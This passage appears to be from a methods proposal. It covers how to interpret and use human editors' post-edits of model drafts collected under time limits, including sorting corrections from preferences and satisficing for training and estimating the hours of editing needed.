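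Real results would be harder to interpret. With only 50 drafts per limit, an increase from 20 to 25 changed phrases could easily be chance. One post-edit may contain all three kinds of change, so the developer should count each kind separately. The developer should also repeat the later choice with B's post-edits, and add editors before treating any edit as generally preferred.

Depending on the results, a developer could use the edits differently in training. Error corrections could be used to train a model for everyone, and A's preferences to train a model for A. Where editors were satisficing, the post-edits from the longer limit or the rewrites would be better texts to imitate, and the developer shouldn't count unedited drafts as approved. No one seems to have trained a model on edits sorted this way. A fair test would compare such a model with one trained on the same edits unsorted.

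The time limits keep the editing to at most 5.6 hours. If each of the 50 rewrites takes five minutes and each of the 100 later choices takes 30 seconds, the whole collection takes at most about 11 hours. A company could run this on a small sample of its drafts and use the results to interpret its much larger log of ordinary edits, as long as the editors, instructions and drafts are similar in both.
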